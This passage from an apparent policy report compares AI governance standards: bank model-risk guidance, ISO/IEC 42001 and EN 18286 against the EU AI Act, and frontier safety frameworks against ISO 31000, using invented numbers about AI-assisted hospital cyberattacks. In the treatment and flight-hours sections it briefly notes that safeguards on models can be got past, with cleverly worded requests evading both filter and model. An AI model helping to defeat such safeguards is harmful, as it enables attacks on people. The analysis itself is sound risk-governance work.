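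The speed of progress is another reason, since the 2011 guidance lasted 15 years, but detailed advice on the language models of April 2026 might have been out of date within a year. Regulators can also supervise banks without special guidance. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were asking banks about AI vendors, human oversight and "kill switches", relying partly on model-risk management to do so.

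But examiners' questions also show why the lack of guidance was a problem. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, stresses that banks must still address the risks without definitive guidance. A bank in June therefore had to satisfy its examiner without knowing which answers would be acceptable. Some banks might have delayed useful tools out of caution, and less careful banks might have assumed that systems excluded from the guidance needed little checking.

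The gap also left banks without specific advice on their least predictable systems. They had guidance on validating a simple loan-default model, but none on validating an agent that could move customers' money. A particular concern in American Banker's article is agents that work together, because one agent's output becomes the next one's input. If five agents each handle 98% of cases correctly, and none corrects another's mistakes, the whole chain gets only about 90% right. Validating each agent separately would miss that the overall process fails in about one case in ten.

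The agencies could have excluded generative AI only from the tests that do not fit it and kept the principle of effective challenge. Effective challenge requires only a competent person who did not build the system, has no stake in its success and can have it changed or switched off, so it can be applied even where there is no outcome to analyse. It is as useful for a system that summarises complaints as for a model that predicts defaults. The OCC's November framework takes a similar approach. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that, under the framework, some model-risk principles "may be instructive" for generative and agentic AI, with the scope, frequency and independence of the work adapted to each use.

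This is still only advice to examiners, and it covers only the banks that the OCC supervises. It also addresses how a bank uses a model, not the company that trained it. If hundreds of banks use the same flawed language model, the risk at each bank may look manageable to its own examiner while all of them make the same mistake at once. The 2011 guidance told each bank to consider what its models had in common, but a bank cannot see which models its competitors use.

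## ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 as management systems for AI developers

A bank can test a language model and restrict its use, but the company that trained the model decides what goes into it, how to test it and when to change it. Two management-system standards cover such companies. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026 for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act.

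ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 overlap a good deal but serve different purposes. According to *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for BSI clients, ISO/IEC 42001 is about whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 is about whether its quality management system keeps each of its AI systems in line with the EU AI Act.

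### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001 keeps ISO's shared clause structure and most of the common wording, so a quality manager who knows ISO 9001 would find its main clauses largely familiar. The company's policy and objectives concern AI, and the resources it must provide include data and computing power.

The main addition is an AI system impact assessment. The company must assess how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the results and consider them in its risk assessment. This partly solves the problem of the solvent factory, because a company that follows the standard can't leave the town downstream out of its analysis. But the company still sets its own risk criteria, so it can record the harm to the town and then accept it.

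Annex A lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks, in nine groups: policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. For example, one control covers recording where data came from, and another covers letting staff report concerns. Most controls are a sentence or two long, and Annex B explains how to put them into practice. The control on testing requires the company to define its test measures and when to use them, but doesn't set a pass mark.

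Companies do not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. A company first decides which controls it needs for its own risks, then checks them against Annex A for anything it missed, and may add controls of its own. It records its reasons for including or leaving out each control in a "statement of applicability", an idea borrowed from the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001. A company that sells a translation model but uses no AI in its own work might leave out the controls on responsible use. An auditor can reject a poor reason, but two certified companies may still have quite different controls, and a customer can't see those differences from the certificates alone.

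ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025, sets requirements for the companies that issue these certificates. It supplements the general rules for certifying management systems, which deal with matters such as impartiality, by adding requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time an audit should take. Without that knowledge, an auditor with 20 years' experience inspecting food factories, for example, may not realise that a test proves little if the model saw the answers during training. The standard covers the auditing of management systems, so meeting it does not qualify auditors to test models.

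### What developers' certificates cover

Several companies that build advanced models have announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, an American certification body, had certified its AI management system. Microsoft's first certificate, in 2025, covered its office assistants Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Google has announced one for Google Cloud.

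These scopes differ a lot. Anthropic described its certificate as covering the company's management system for AI, while Amazon's and Microsoft's covered particular products. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, so a certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon runs the service, not how the other developers trained their models. Amazon's and Anthropic's first certificates also predate ISO/IEC 42006.

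Certification is useful because an outside auditor can find lapses that a developer's managers might otherwise never hear about. Suppose a developer's policy requires a test of hacking ability before every release, but engineers in a hurry skip the test for 5 of the year's 50 releases. An auditor who examines ten releases at random has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. The developer then has to find out why the test was skipped and prevent it from happening again.

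The standard contains no limit to compare the results with, so the auditor would find it harder to object that the test is too easy or that the developer tolerates too much hacking ability. A certificate also normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year, and a developer may release several generations of models in that time without needing a new certificate.

A buyer can reasonably conclude that a certified developer has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks by its own criteria, and mostly follows its own procedures within the certificate's scope. The certificate doesn't show that a given model is accurate, fair, safe or compliant with the AI Act.

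### Why Europe wrote its own standard

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the rules on high-risk AI. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). For quality management, they wrote their own standard instead of adopting or adapting an existing international one.

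One reason is that the Act is a product-safety law. It places duties on companies for each system they sell, while ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with the organisation. Naderi and colleagues point out that neither ISO 9001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy and for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Companies can also choose which ISO/IEC 42001 controls to apply, including those on data, but the Act makes data management compulsory.

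The biggest change is the definition of quality. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went out for comment in October, drops ISO 9001's focus on customers and defines quality as characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee acknowledges the difference in a note to the definition. It changed other parts of the draft before publication, but Naderi and colleagues describe the final definition in much the same way.

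The change matters most when the person who pays for a system is not the person it affects. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool may be satisfied if it produces a short list quickly. The applicants did not choose the tool and can't switch to a competitor. A provider certified under ISO 9001 must still obey equality law, but the standard requires it to monitor only employers' satisfaction. Under EN 18286, a tool that unlawfully discriminates is a poor-quality product even if every employer is satisfied.

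This is clearer than WHO's guideline for medicines regulators, which widened the meaning of "customer" without ranking the people it included. The drawback is that the draft counts only needs that are "stated and obligatory", while ISO's usual definition of a requirement also includes things people generally expect even if nobody has written them down. For example, an applicant might reasonably expect a person to read her letter before rejecting her, but under the draft this would be part of quality only if the law required it.

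The draft EN 18286 resembles ISO 13485, the medical-device standard, which also replaced customer satisfaction with legal compliance. It uses the ISO 13485 headings "management responsibility" and "product realization". Naderi and colleagues describe the draft as having two layers. One covers running the organisation and is close to ISO/IEC 42001, while the other follows each AI system from design to retirement and is closer to ISO 13485. A device maker that already has an ISO 13485 system can build the new requirements into it.

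### Article 17 and the three standards

Article 17(1) of the Act lists 13 items that a provider's quality management system must include. The European Commission's *Article 17* gives the current text, which also requires providers to document the system. The table compares each item with the three standards. The clause numbers in the last column are from the October 2025 draft, and some changed in the published version.

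| Article 17(1) requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A strategy for complying with the Act, including when a system changes | No such strategy, although products must meet legal requirements | No such strategy, although the company must consider its legal duties | A written strategy and a procedure for reviewing changes (4.4, 9.3) |
| (b) Procedures for design and for checking the design | General design controls | Controls the company selects | Complete, checkable requirements for each AI system (8.3) |
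| (c) Procedures for development and quality control | General controls on production and release | Controls the company selects | Checks on each system before release (8.4) |
| (d) Tests before, during and after development | General checks on products | Measures and criteria the company defines | Test plans with limits for acceptable results (8.4) |
| (e) The technical standards to apply, and other means where these fall short | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Evidence for each legal requirement that harmonised standards don't fully cover (4.4) |
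| (f) Data management | Nothing specific | Controls on data quality, origin and preparation, which the company selects | Procedures from acquiring data to deleting or archiving it (8.5) |
| (g) The risk management system that Article 9 requires | Risks to the quality system and its results | Risk and impact assessments with the company's own criteria | Required, with the details in a separate standard (8.1) |
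| (h) Monitoring after sale | Customer satisfaction and some support after delivery | A control on monitoring, which the company selects | Active monitoring of each system until nobody uses it (9.4) |
| (i) Reporting serious incidents | Nothing specific | A plan for telling users, if the company selects that control | Reports to the authorities by set deadlines (9.5) |
| (j) Communication with authorities, customers and others | Mainly customers | General rules on communication | Procedures for dealing with authorities, and duties to inform others (7.3) |
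| (k) Record-keeping | Covered | Covered | Covered, with a technical file for each system (4.5, 8.7) |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Resources and suppliers | Resources and suppliers | Covered, including outside data and models (7.1, 9.2) |
| (m) Responsibilities of managers and staff | Covered | Covered | Covered, including responsibility for risks to rights (5.3) |

The general standards come closest on the last three items, which any well-run company needs. The biggest gaps are in items that only make sense under a particular law, such as reporting to an authority. Items such as testing fall in between, because the older standards cover them but leave more of the content to the company.

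The table also shows why a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would not have to start again for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the two standards as high for scope, leadership, planning, support and review, and weakest for the controls on individual products. These ratings are their own, and BSI sells certification and training. But the draft of EN 18286 supports their assessment, since the committee took several of the management clauses from ISO/IEC 42001 and copied one on records word for word.

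### A CV-screening tool under both standards

Suppose a company with 40 employees sells a tool that ranks CVs. It built the tool on a language model from a large AI developer. Employers in five EU countries use the tool to decide whom to interview. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) names hiring as one of the main examples of high-risk AI, because biased decisions can do serious harm.

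**Documents.** Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would write an AI policy, a risk assessment, an impact assessment that considers the applicants, and a statement of applicability. All but the impact assessment could cover all its products together. The EN 18286 draft requires much more documentation of the tool itself. The company has to define the tool's intended purpose, for example ranking applicants for office jobs while a recruiter makes the final decision. It then has to turn the law into checkable requirements. The Act's rule on human oversight might become a requirement that the recruiter can see every rejected CV and reverse the ranking. The company also has to write a technical file for the authorities and instructions for employers.

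To test the tool, the company could compare its rankings with those of experienced recruiters. If the target is agreement on 85% of CVs and the tool reaches 88%, the tool passes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could accept this test if it matched the company's policy and the risks the company had identified. But recruiters may have the same biases as the tool, so agreement with them is weak evidence of fairness.

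The draft advises providers to consider consulting the people a system may affect, and gives recruitment as its example of a case where consulting workers and their representatives is essential. A trade union might suggest checking how a recruitment tool treats applicants who took parental leave. The company could copy 2,000 CVs, adding a year's leave to each copy and changing nothing else. Suppose the tool short-lists both CVs in 400 pairs, only the original in 100, and only the copy in 40. If leave made no difference, a split as uneven as 100 to 40 would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

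This gap of three percentage points could be unlawful indirect discrimination, since women take most parental leave. Under EN 18286, the company can't dismiss the gap just because employers haven't complained. It has to assess the risk to applicants' rights and fix the tool if the risk is unacceptable. But the standard doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. The draft requires test plans to include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable" measures, but the company chooses them.

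A careful company could reach the same result under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard's impact assessment covers effects on individuals, so the company might well think of parental leave. But a less careful company would find it easier under this standard to set a target that concerned only its customers.

The company retrains the tool, cutting the gap to one point, and starts selling it. Six months later, the developer of the underlying language model releases an update, and the gap returns to three points. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company might notice if it had selected the monitoring control and decided to keep checking for bias.

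The EN 18286 draft requires active, systematic monitoring of each system for as long as anyone uses it. Where applicable, the procedures have to define what counts as a failure, such as a single event, a series of events or a gradual drift. The company could rerun the 2,000 pairs after every update and investigate any increase in the gap of more than half a point. If the company can't observe the tool directly because employers keep the data, its instructions to them have to include appropriate monitoring where needed to reduce risk.

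The company also has to control the language model through its own quality system, which is difficult if the developer won't explain the update. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives it some help by requiring a supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs. Suppliers that breach this duty can be fined. The duty covers general-purpose models, including open-source ones, so a large developer may have to help its customers comply with Article 17 even if it sells no high-risk systems itself.

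The draft also lets providers plan some changes in advance, much like the FDA's change control plans. The company could describe its yearly retraining, the tests and pass marks before it sells the tool. But an unexpected update from a supplier would need a new review.

If 100,000 people with a year's leave on their CVs apply through the tool, a gap of three percentage points means about 3,000 fewer of them are shortlisted. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company would follow its own plan for informing employers, if it had selected that control. Under the Act, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident, just as a death can. The draft requires such a breach to be reported to the authorities within 15 days. Deaths must be reported within ten days, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

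Even the draft could have misled the company, because it gave the two-day limit only for critical infrastructure. The Act also applies that limit to a "widespread infringement", which can include an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states. A tool used in five countries might well fall under the shorter deadline, so the company should check the law as well as the standard.

Probably only the company would check its quality system before the tool went on sale, because the Act lets providers of hiring tools assess themselves. Naderi and colleagues write, however, that any provider of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. An authority can demand the documents later. Under the 2026 amendments, if the large AI developer sold a CV-screening tool based on its own model, the EU AI Office would supervise it in place of the national authorities.

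### How far the legal benefit reaches

EN 18286 is voluntary, but providers have a legal reason to adopt it: the presumption of conformity that comes with citation in the Official Journal. The law firm CMS explains that a provider must comply with the standard's mandatory clauses to benefit from this presumption. An authority can still show that the provider is breaking the law.

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules. European Parliament Research reported later that month that it was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act so far.

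Annex ZA, a table at the back of such standards, lists the parts of the law they cover. In the October 2025 draft, it listed the 13 items in Article 17(1), the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after sale, and the duty in Article 11 to draw up technical documentation before sale. The item on risk management counted only if the provider also had a risk management system that complied with Article 9. The draft did not cover Article 17(2), which lets providers adapt the quality system to their size.

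The annex left out most of the rules on the AI system itself, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC are writing other standards for these, such as prEN 18228 on risk. The CV company could therefore have an exemplary quality system, with the full presumption of conformity with Article 17, and still sell a tool that was too inaccurate to be legal. Until the other standards are ready, EN 18286 mostly helps providers organise evidence that they must produce in some other way, so CEN-CENELEC's announcement that it "changes everything" overstates its current effect.

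They have more time to do so than the Act first allowed. The EU gave the delay in preparing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in its July 2026 amendments. The current dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and toys. The original date was 2 August 2027.

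Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the CV company starts selling its tool in November 2027 and never changes the design much, the high-risk rules may not apply to it for years. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid large improvements afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

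Mondaq's *EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. If the CV company had a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine would be €150,000. The amended Act lets small companies without partner or linked companies meet some parts of Article 17 in a simplified way, but the level of protection is supposed to stay the same. The Commission has to write guidelines on which parts can be simplified.

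### Little help for general-purpose models

EN 18286 is much less useful to a company that only trains general-purpose models. Article 17 doesn't apply to such models, and the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026, as European Parliament Research notes. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

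A developer with no high-risk systems could still follow EN 18286 voluntarily. Naderi and colleagues checked how many of its clauses would work for such a provider. They estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47% and that another 37% would need reinterpreting. The remaining 16%, which they call the regulatory core, would have nothing to refer to. They warn that the certified "quality" would mean almost nothing unless the provider declared which substitute requirements it was using.

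EN 18286 defines quality as obeying the law, so what it requires depends on how much law there is. A frontier developer in a country with few AI rules could satisfy it very easily. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids this problem because its impact assessment applies whether or not a law covers the harm.

### In defence of ISO/IEC 42001

An international standard also saves companies work. A developer with customers in Tokyo, São Paulo and Paris can show all of them the same ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, whereas the legal benefit of EN 18286 is limited to Europe. ISO/IEC 42001 covers companies that use AI as well as those that sell it, so a bank and its AI supplier can use the same terms and similar procedures. A company that already has ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 can add the AI parts to its existing system of audits, training and records.

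BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* describes how a company can prepare for EN 18286 by comparing its existing ISO/IEC 42001 system with its duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that haven't adopted ISO/IEC 42001 can extend another quality system instead.

Flexibility also helps because AI changes quickly. If the standard had listed tests in December 2023, many would probably be too easy for today's models, and companies would still have to run them. A developer that chooses its own tests can replace them when they stop being informative. Many uses of AI also carry little risk, and a company whose model sorts holiday photos does not need the same controls as one whose model sorts job applicants.

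### Certifying the process

ISO/IEC 42001 is usually criticized for certifying a process and not its results. This matters more for AI than for the hospital bakery, which has to obey food law, because for many AI risks nobody outside the company has set a limit. The company then chooses the scope, the controls, the tests and the acceptable level of risk, and the auditor mainly checks that these choices are consistent and that staff follow them.

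EN 18286 fixes part of this by requiring the provider to monitor its systems, report serious incidents, and treat harm to rejected applicants as a failure of quality. But it is still a management-system standard, and Naderi and colleagues stress that it is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing whether a product complies with the Act. The numbers needed to judge whether the CV tool is good enough have to come from elsewhere.

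The companion standards may supply some of those numbers, or at least agreed ways to measure them. The committees that write these standards are private bodies, and many of their members work for the companies that will use the result. Yet a harmonised standard has legal effects for people who had no part in writing it. In November, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

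Companies could make process certificates more informative without waiting for new standards. A developer could publish the scope of its certificate, its statement of applicability and its criteria for judging a risk acceptable. Customers could then see whether it had committed to a demanding test or an easy one. An employer considering the CV tool could ask for the results of the parental-leave test along with the certificate. The provider would have an incentive to run the test well, because a competitor might publish better results.

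## General risk-management standards and frontier AI safety frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 leave AI developers to decide how much risk is too much. Frontier developers have tried to decide this for the most dangerous capabilities in frontier safety frameworks, which specify the tests and safeguards that each capability triggers. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and around the time of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publishing one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists frameworks from twelve developers.

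*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies' early safety frameworks generally did not build on or refer to the risk-management literature. Later that year, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five frameworks with the general risk-management standards step by step. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since published newer documents, some of which are closer to the standards.

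### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000 divides risk management into five steps. An organisation sets the scope and its risk criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria, and treats those that are too high. Throughout, it consults the people concerned, keeps records and reviews the results. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, keeps this process and adds guidance on AI, including a list of sources of risk such as opaque models and immature technology. Like ISO 31000, it contains only guidance.

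Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes excellent code. One risk is that criminals will use it to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. Assume that they now make 200 serious attempts a year. To succeed, they have to find a weakness (which they manage in 20% of attempts), use it to get in (50% of the time), and spread through the network before anyone notices (10% of the time). The chance that an attempt succeeds is:

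0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

Two attacks therefore succeed in an average year. These numbers are invented to illustrate what each step requires and what the frameworks do instead.

### Scope and criteria

Under ISO 31000, an organisation begins by describing what a system is for and where people will use it. A company that sells scheduling software to hospitals can do this in a page, but the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't, because the same model may write payroll software, translate poems and test a bank's defences. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain how developers should establish the scope and context for such a model. They suggest that a developer can at least describe its own internal uses, and learn about other uses from customer contracts and monitoring after release.

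The developer also needs risk criteria. ISO/IEC 23894 advises it to decide how to measure likelihood and consequences and how to handle combinations of risks, but leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. For example, the developer might decide that the model should lead to no more than one additional successful attack on a hospital a year.

Frontier safety frameworks use capability thresholds instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three capability tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model offers about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model gives small groups a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out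 new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm normally means probability multiplied by damage, but the framework gives no figure for either. It is also unclear, according to Ziosi and colleagues, whether the same threshold tier represents the same level of risk in different fields, such as hacking and biological weapons.

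### Identifying risks

Under ISO 31000, risk identification is an open search for anything that could go wrong, including possible effects on vulnerable groups and gaps in the organisation's knowledge. Frontier AI safety frameworks concentrate on a short list of risks; OpenAI's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. These criteria keep the list manageable, but they can exclude serious risks that nobody can measure and slow harms that add up to as much as sudden ones.

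A broader search would turn up other ways the model could endanger hospitals. The hospitals' own programmers might introduce new weaknesses by using it, or someone might steal the model and remove its safeguards. Chemical engineers search for such problems with a method called HAZOP, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Here, "more" might lead the team to ask what would happen if a gang ran 10,000 copies of the model at once.

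A fixed list makes it harder to overlook the worst risks. In a register with 300 entries, catastrophic cyberattacks might be easy to miss among routine risks such as late invoices and staff turnover. In newer frameworks, developers try to combine a fixed list with a broader search for risks. Google DeepMind, for example, now describes a search that draws on lists of known risks, outside research and the model's characteristics, although the search still leads to four areas of risk.

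### Two meanings of "evaluation"

In ISO 31000, risk analysis means working out how likely a risk is and how serious its consequences would be, and risk evaluation means comparing the result with the organization's risk criteria. AI developers use "evaluation" to mean a test of the model, which ISO 31000 would treat as part of analysis. A company can therefore say it has evaluated the risk of cyberattacks when it has only measured how well its model can hack.

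Suppose the model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. To estimate risk from that score, the developer has to know how many criminals would use the model, what currently holds them back, and how quickly hospitals fix security weaknesses. If the criminals' main difficulty is collecting ransoms without getting caught, even a very good hacking model might lead to few additional attacks.

Now suppose that experts study the results and estimate that the model would help criminals find a weakness in 40% of attempts instead of 20%, and spread unnoticed 20% of the time instead of 10%. An attempt's chance of success rises to:

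0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04

Eight of the 200 attempts each year would then succeed, six more than before. The developer's limit was one additional success a year, so the risk needs treatment.

Ziosi and colleagues found that the 2025 frameworks seldom explained how test results translated into likelihood and severity. OpenAI has since written in its framework that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also assumes that a model may prove more capable in real use than in a one-time test. This is an improvement, but the framework contains no estimates, so outsiders can't tell from it how much risk OpenAI accepts.

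A developer may also have to decide before its tests give a clear answer. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its framework, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is sensible, because proof might not come until there is an attack. But the announcement concerned what the model might be able to do, and estimating how many attacks would follow requires other information as well.

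### Treating the risk

ISO 31000 calls for the organisation to choose treatments, explain why it chose them, check that they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer in the example could filter out suspicious requests, close suspicious accounts, and train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks.

If these safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting useful help, 180 attempts have the old 1% chance of success and 20 have the new 4% chance. That makes 2.6 successful attacks a year, or 0.6 more than without the model, which is within the limit. If the safeguards stop only 80%, there are 3.2 successful attacks a year, or 1.2 more, which is over the limit, and the developer shouldn't release the model.

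It is difficult to know whether the true figure is 80% or 90%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., April 2026), a survey, describes a public competition in which people carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models from seven companies. This shows that a determined criminal has many options, but it doesn't establish how often a typical one would succeed.

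Google DeepMind's framework comes quite close to the standards on this point. When a model reaches a critical level, the company assesses the remaining risk and writes a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have misused similar ones. It may also consider what other companies' public models can already do.

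The last factor is an example of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a baseline. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, another release may add very little. But every developer can make the same argument. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds 0.9 attacks a year compared with the best model already available. Each release stays below the limit of one, but together they add 4.5.

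A fixed baseline avoids this. For its second tier for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures its critical levels for misuse against a world without generative AI, but it can still consider competitors' current models when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

Developers also have to consider the benefits to defenders. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, points out that many cyber capabilities serve both attack and defence. If hospitals used the model to fix weaknesses, so that criminals found one in only 10% of attempts, the number of successful attacks would fall back to two. But a hospital may need months to update its systems, and criminals could use the model on the day of its release. The developer could reduce this problem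 by giving hospitals and software companies access first.

### What the frameworks add

The frameworks also contain useful ideas that the general standards lack, such as early triggers. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80% on some test, scores are rising by five points a month, and full assessments happen every three months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 65%. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51 gives detailed advice on risk analysis but doesn't cover leading indicators of this kind.

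Several frameworks also set up channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. An employee who notices a customer scanning hospital networks for weaknesses needs to know whom to tell, and whoever they tell needs the authority to suspend the account. Some frameworks provide for outside experts to test a model or its safeguards, which is rare in risk standards.

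The frameworks can also be more specific about decisions than general standards, which have to suit organizations of all kinds. Meta's 2025 framework linked its thresholds to three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release.

Anthropic has put more emphasis on explaining its decisions. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a major revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and provides for risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review. GovAI, a research organisation, assessed the February version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It found that the reports and roadmap made the company more transparent but still relied largely on the company's own account. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

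*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk-management standards. The median score was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, with results ranging from 39% on analysing and evaluating risks to 75% on governance.

One explanation in the paper is that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, but parts of frontier AI risk analysis have yet to be developed. This seems plausible, because a bank and an AI developer can organise a risk committee in much the same way, but no other industry has a ready-made method for estimating how many attacks a language model will cause. The scores are based on what companies wrote, so they would be too low for a company that did more than it promised and too high for one that broke its promises.

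### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation is a common example of how precise risk criteria can be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once per billion flight hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is equivalent to:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 114,155 years

One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. If the world's airliners together flew 70 million hours a year, they would reach it in about 14 years.

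Aviation regulators derived the number from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure.

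An AI model has no obvious equivalent of the flight hour, though one candidate is the conversation. If people have a billion conversations a day with a popular model, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A limit per conversation would also allow more catastrophes as the model became more popular.

A calendar year is better because the public cares about how often catastrophes happen, regardless of how much a model is used. British nuclear regulators use annual limits. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the regulators consider a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year unacceptable and one below one in a million broadly acceptable. But an annual limit for each model must account for the number of models. If 20 models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

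A limit is also of little use if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. Aircraft makers can't test a new design for billions of hours, so they combine the failure rates of its parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Aircraft makers have good data on pumps and can keep two of them separate so that one fault is unlikely to disable both.

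A developer might try the same calculation with safeguards. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in 1,000, and the model complies with one in 1,000. If these failures were independent, only one request in a million would get through. But a request worded cleverly enough to get past the filter may well get past the model too. If half of the requests that get past the filter also get past the model, one in 2,000 gets through, which is 500 times as many. Attacks are also deliberate, unlike pump failures. Attackers keep trying until they find something that works, and then share it.

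A failure rate for AI would therefore have to come from several sources, such as model tests, experiments on how much the model helps people, reports of real attacks and expert judgement. The result would be far less certain than the failure rate of a pump. A developer could probably defend an estimate that a model will lead to "between one and ten" hospital attacks a year, but not one that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion.

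### Working backwards from an acceptable risk

Campos and colleagues propose a way to connect capability thresholds to likelihood and severity. The developer starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk it must not exceed. It then chooses a measure of danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, and a measure of how well its safeguards work. For a given tolerance and level of danger, the developer can work out how good the safeguards must be.

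In the hospital example, the tolerance is one extra attack a year, and the model would cause six without safeguards. The safeguards therefore have to stop at least five-sixths of attackers, or about 83%, from getting useful help. If the next model raised the chance of success to 12%, there would be 24 successful attacks, 22 more than without AI. The safeguards would then have to stop more than 95% of attackers. If the developer couldn't achieve that, Campos and colleagues would have it pause development until it could.

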